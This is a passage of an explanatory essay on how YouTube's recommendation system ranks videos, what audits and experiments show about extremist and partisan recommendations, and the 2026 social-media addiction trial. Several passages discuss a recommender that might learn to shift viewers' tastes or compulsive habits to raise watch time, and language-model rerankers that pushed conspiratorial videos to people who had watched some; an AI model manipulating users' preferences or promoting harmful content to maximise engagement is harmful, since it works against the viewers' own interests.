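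Kumthekar and colleagues also dealt with position bias, the tendency to click whatever is near the top. If Ruth clicks the first video partly because it comes first, a network trained on that click will overrate the video and place it high again, where it will get more clicks. To correct for this, they added a small side network that received the video's position and the type of device. During training, the system added the side network's output to the main network's, so the side network could account for the advantage of a high position. YouTube then left position out when it ranked new candidates. The side network increased engagement by 0.24% in a live test, while treating position as an ordinary feature reduced it by 0.07%.

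YouTube was changing its company-wide targets in the same period. In *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported that the company had introduced this measure to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones, but had not decided how to calculate it. A spokeswoman told them that YouTube had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube may therefore have been phasing out the system in the 2016 paper when its engineers presented it.

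By 2021 YouTube had defined "valued watchtime" as time spent on videos that viewers rated four or five stars out of five in a survey. Most people don't answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict the rating each viewer would give. YouTube could check the predictions against survey answers held out of training, but those answers came only from people who respond to surveys, and people who don't may have different tastes.

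Extremist videos can also get high ratings, because the viewers of an extremist channel are mostly people who like it, as Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed out to Bergen and Shaw. She found more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on the latest videos of one channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Ratings alone would therefore not stop a system from recommending such videos to that audience. YouTube uses separate classifiers, trained on human judgements, to demote some of them.

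*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system that replaces hand-tuned formulas. YouTube adopted the system, which takes separate predictions of short-term behaviour and learns to choose a whole list of videos that maximises long-term satisfaction. The researchers still had to choose what counted as satisfaction, and they added a method to keep the trade-offs between different goals stable.

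YouTube's help page now lists two goals for the system, helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. In the 2026 interview that PPC Land covered, Beaupré said that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". He gave the example of someone who keeps watching in the hope of a payoff that never comes. The weight of each metric also varies between people and situations. Time spent may matter more on a television, and a like may be more informative on a phone, where the button is easier to press. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much weight watch time still has.

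YouTube's ranking function uses predicted user ratings alongside other signals, and people tend to give higher ratings to familiar material. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos that are equally familiar to their viewers. Suppose Ruth often watches a tennis channel, and the model predicts that she will give its new video 4.5 stars, the average for channels people know that well. The video's adjusted score is 1.0. A video from an unfamiliar cookery channel has a prediction of 4.0 against an average of 3.6 for equally unfamiliar channels, so it scores 1.11 and ranks above the tennis video on this signal.

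In live tests, viewers spent a larger share of their time on material that was new to them, and total watch time stayed about the same. The confidence intervals printed for the method do not contain its own estimates, so only the direction of these results is usable. YouTube has deployed the adjustment, but it removes some real information, since people often return to a channel because they like it. In 2016, Covington and colleagues found that a viewer's history with a channel was among their most powerful features.

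## Testing what the recommendations do to viewers

In 2018 two critics argued that a system built to maximise watch time would favour anything that held people's attention, including extremist videos and viewing that people could not control. Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations before leaving Google in 2013, told the Guardian that watch time had been the priority and "everything else was considered a distraction". He left before Google built the 2016 networks, so he was describing an earlier system. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist, wrote in the New York Times that YouTube seemed to recommend ever more extreme versions of whatever people watched. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recounts her examples: Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, Hillary Clinton's videos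 to left-wing conspiracy theories, and jogging to ultramarathons.

The 2016 method ranks videos by expected watch time, whether or not they are extreme. Suppose Ruth would click a news report 10% of the time and watch it for 200 seconds, and would click a conspiracy documentary 4% of the time and watch it for 1,500 seconds. Their expected watch times are 20 and 60 seconds, so the documentary ranks higher. A long tennis final with the same figures as the documentary would rank just as high. Whether the method favours extreme videos therefore depends on how people respond to them. Researchers have to test separately whether YouTube recommends these videos, whether people watch them as a result, and whether watching them changes anyone's opinions.

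### How watch time can mislead

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a viewer with inconsistent preferences. An impulsive side reacts to the next video, while a reflective side considers whether watching is worth the time. The platform observes only what the viewer does, so it can't easily tell which side made the choice.

In a simplified version, each time a clip ends, Ruth watches another on impulse with probability p. Otherwise she stops to think and closes the app. She watches 1/(1 − p) clips on average, which is two when p is 0.5 and ten when p is 0.9. A change to the recommendations that raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies her viewing by five, even if she later thinks the extra eight clips wasted her evening. Better videos can also lengthen a visit, so a rise in watch time alone doesn't show whether she is better off. YouTube's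 later satisfaction surveys are one way to find out what viewers think on reflection.

A feedback loop can skew recommendations even if watch time reflects Ruth's wishes perfectly. Suppose she likes tennis and cookery equally and watches half of whatever the app shows her. If the app happens to show her eight tennis videos and two cookery videos, she watches four on tennis and one on cookery. Judging by her record, she now appears to strongly prefer tennis, and a model trained on that record will show her more of it. The 2016 ranking network was more exposed to this problem than the candidate generation network, because it learned from impressions that YouTube had chosen rather than from all viewing.

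Both problems can arise without the system planning ahead. The 2016 ranking network estimates watch time for one impression at a time, and its training doesn't reward it for making Ruth keener on conspiracy videos next month. The concern that a system might learn to change viewers' tastes applies more to YouTube's later REINFORCE model, which optimised over longer periods. But the engineers also used A/B tests to choose between versions of the 2016 system, so a version that gradually changed people's habits could have been chosen if a test ran long enough to detect the extra viewing.

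### YouTube's 2019 changes and the demand for extreme videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting phony miracle cures or claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1% of its videos. The videos stayed on the site, where people could still find them through searches and subscriptions. That December YouTube reported a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to.

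The 70% figure comes from YouTube, which also decided which videos counted. Some outside evidence also suggests a decrease. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, describes a study that tracked the recommendations over time and found that conspiracy videos became less common among them. Someone who started from a conspiracy video could still be recommended more.

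The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips put more weight on the audience. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, summarise Munger and Phillips's argument in terms of supply and demand. YouTube lets the makers of extremist videos reach people who already hold extreme views, and advertising money encourages the makers to produce more. If this argument is right, YouTube still bears some responsibility, but changing the ranking would do less than critics expect, because many viewers would seek the videos out anyway.

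### What YouTube recommends to automated viewers

Researchers can test the recommendations without a human audience by using sock puppets, which are automated browsers that imitate viewers. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 of them. They gave each video a political score based on the Twitter users who had shared it:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R and L are the numbers of times those users followed prominent right-wing and left-wing accounts. Slant runs from −1 for very left-wing to +1 for very right-wing. If the users followed right-wing accounts 30 times and left-wing accounts 10 times, the video's slant is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5.

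Each sock puppet watched 100 videos from one of five political groups, for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded its home page and had the puppet follow a series of "up next" recommendations. The home page reflected the earlier viewing. The top recommendation was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing puppets, and very left-wing for 58.0% of the very left-wing ones.

The trails gave little evidence that YouTube steadily recommends more extreme videos. Over 20 steps, the average slant of the like-minded videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right-wing puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing ones. However, the share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell.

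Many viewers can see a problematic channel recommended even if such recommendations are rare. If each recommendation has a 2% chance of coming from a problematic channel, the chance of seeing at least one among 20 recommendations is about 33%. In the audit, 36.1% of the puppets saw at least one. The list of problematic channels included QAnon and white identitarian channels, but also channels labelled "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", so some of these encounters had little to do with extremism.

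The puppets always followed the recommendations, while a real viewer can ignore them. The puppets also watched every training video for 30 seconds, so a system that learns from watch time had no differences between those videos to learn from. The audit is therefore better evidence about the effect of a political viewing history than about the effect of ranking by watch time.

Audits have reached opposite conclusions about which side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right. Even puppets trained on moderate videos got more right-leaning recommendations than moderate or left-leaning ones. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) reports the opposite, based on an experiment with 360 bots divided evenly among six political groups. The 2023 study sorted its bots using an existing classification rather than scores from Twitter, and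 created a new Google account for each one. Differences like these may explain the conflict, but neither result is secure enough to settle the direction of any bias.

### What real viewers choose

Browsing records show what people actually watch, unlike tests that use bots to follow recommendations. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, studied the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. The audience for far-right videos was small and stable as a share of news viewers, and people's political viewing on YouTube resembled what they read elsewhere. As Liu and colleagues note, the study also found that people often reached far-right videos through links on other sites.

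This study matters here because it covers the years just after the 2016 paper, including three years before the 2019 demotions, while most of the other evidence comes from later systems. But browsing logs record the pages people visited, not the recommendations they saw and ignored, so the study can't isolate the effect of the ranking.

Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) combined survey answers with browsing data from 1,181 Americans in 2020. Viewing of extremist channels was concentrated among a small group who already had high racial and gender resentment. Many of them subscribed to the channels or arrived through outside links, and people who didn't subscribe rarely had these channels recommended to them. The findings fit the view that viewers' demand matters, but a recommendation could still have introduced some subscribers to a channel.

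In 2024 Hosseinmardi and another team used "counterfactual bots" to try to separate the effect of a viewer's choices from the effect of the recommendations. Two bots first replay a real person's viewing history, so YouTube has the same information about both. One bot then continues with the videos the person actually chose, while the other picks from the recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between what the two bots watch estimates what the person's own choices added.

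On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest partisan viewers. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, but the home page took longer to adjust.

This result and the finding that YouTube recommends like-minded videos can both be true, because the studies use different comparisons. Suppose 60% of the videos a man chooses are strongly partisan, compared with 5% for the average viewer, and 40% of the videos YouTube recommends to him are strongly partisan. Haroon's team would detect that his recommendations are far more partisan than the average person's viewing, while Hosseinmardi's would detect that they are less partisan than his own. The partisan recommendations could still be harmful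 if he would have lost interest in such videos without them, and a comparison that starts from a partisan viewing history can't show how he acquired that history.

### Changing the objective

The audits above study YouTube's existing ranking, so they can't show what a different objective would do. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) changed the objective but kept the same candidates. They took viewing histories collected between October 2021 and December 2022, used automated accounts to reconstruct the 30 recommendations beside each video, and had three language models reorder them.

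When the researchers asked the models only for the best match to a person's history, the new order narrowed the range of political views. Two of the three models also moved more conspiratorial or extremist videos up the list for people who had already watched some. The third declined most explicitly partisan requests. When the researchers added instructions to broaden the selection and demote conspiratorial or extremist videos, exposure to those videos fell substantially with all three models, and the lists still matched people's interests better than YouTube's own order did.

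This supports part of the critics' case, since a ranking based only on similarity to past behaviour can promote harmful videos to the people most likely to watch them. It also suggests that a platform can reduce the problem without losing much relevance. But the models matched videos to viewing histories and did not predict watch time, and no one watched videos from the new lists. The test used 9,848 overlapping sessions from only 97 people. Human judges also disagreed with the detection method on 38% of the videos it flagged as problematic.

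Ghasemian and colleagues reviewed recent audits and report no extremist "rabbit holes" in YouTube's current system, and only very mild political narrowing. They say the direction of any political bias is still disputed.

### Whether recommendations change opinions

Slanted recommendations matter less if they don't change what people think. To test whether they do, Liu and colleagues built a website that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, then came back a week later to watch videos on the subject. They watched an opening video, then chose four more, one at a time, each from a set of four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, while for the rest the recommendations were evenly split.

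The slanted lists changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives than with balanced lists. Opinions, measured on a scale from 0 for most liberal to 1 for most conservative, hardly changed, and most of the effects on them were too small to distinguish from zero.

The two exceptions were both in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving one step on every five-point question. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they are good evidence against large immediate changes.

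The fourth experiment tested Tufekci's claim more directly. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed about equally extreme. The increasingly extreme sequence had no detectable effect on opinions compared with the other. Moderates' opinions did differ modestly depending on whether they watched liberal or conservative videos, so the experiment could detect at least some kinds of persuasion.

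Slanted lists increased viewing time in some cases and reduced it in others. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video spent 7.3 minutes longer on the site with a slanted list than with a balanced one. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video spent 4.9 minutes less with the slanted list. These differences are large compared with the average visit of 23 minutes. A system that maximised watch time would therefore sometimes do better with the balanced list.

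These experiments are the best evidence here on opinions because they randomly assigned participants to different recommendations. But a 23-minute visit is weak evidence about someone who watches every evening for two years, and the samples were too small to detect effects on a small group of susceptible people. The recommendations also were not based on each participant's own YouTube history. Liu and colleagues chose the two topics partly because experiments on white nationalism or vaccine scepticism would raise serious ethical problems, so some of the topics that worry critics most remain untested.

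### Compulsive viewing and the courts

In 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered whether YouTube makes viewing hard to stop, which none of these political studies tests. The case was against Google and Meta, which owns Instagram. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance.

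On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Half was compensation and half was punishment, and Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million. The suit also accused the companies of failing to warn her about the risks of using their platforms, according to *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026).

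Her lawyers focused on the platforms' design because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. They pointed to endless scrolling, constant notifications, beauty filters and videos that play automatically. Meta replied that she was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. A recommender is difficult to classify as either design or content, because users make the videos but the company decides how to rank them.

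The verdict shows that a jury can hold YouTube responsible for harm caused by the design of its service, but it does not isolate the effect of ranking by watch time. Jurors considered many features together, and they had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, which allowed for other causes. She also began using YouTube around 2012, so she used several generations of its recommender.

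YouTube already compares rankers in A/B tests, so it could test their effect on viewers directly. It would randomly assign people to different ranking objectives, keep autoplay, notifications and everything else the same, and then ask them whether they had watched more than they wanted to.

Google argued that the case "misunderstands YouTube", which it described as a responsibly built streaming platform rather than a social media site. The companies also argued that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. They pointed to records of abuse at home and said that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. The evidence about her home life is relevant to how much of the harm came from the platforms. Whether YouTube counts as social media matters less to the design question, because a streaming service can also use autoplay and recommendations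 to keep people watching.

In early June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, let the verdict stand and refused a new trial. *Google's YouTube settles case over social media harm to children* (Jones, 2026) reports that YouTube settled with another young plaintiff, known as R.K.C., later that month on confidential terms. More than 3,300 similar lawsuits against social media companies were then pending in California's state courts, and another 2,600 in federal court there.

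YouTube filed its notice of appeal on 13 July, less than a week after Meta, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October with Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as defendants. Meta then settled, leaving Snap to face trial alone, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. No ruling on YouTube's appeal had appeared by early December 2026.
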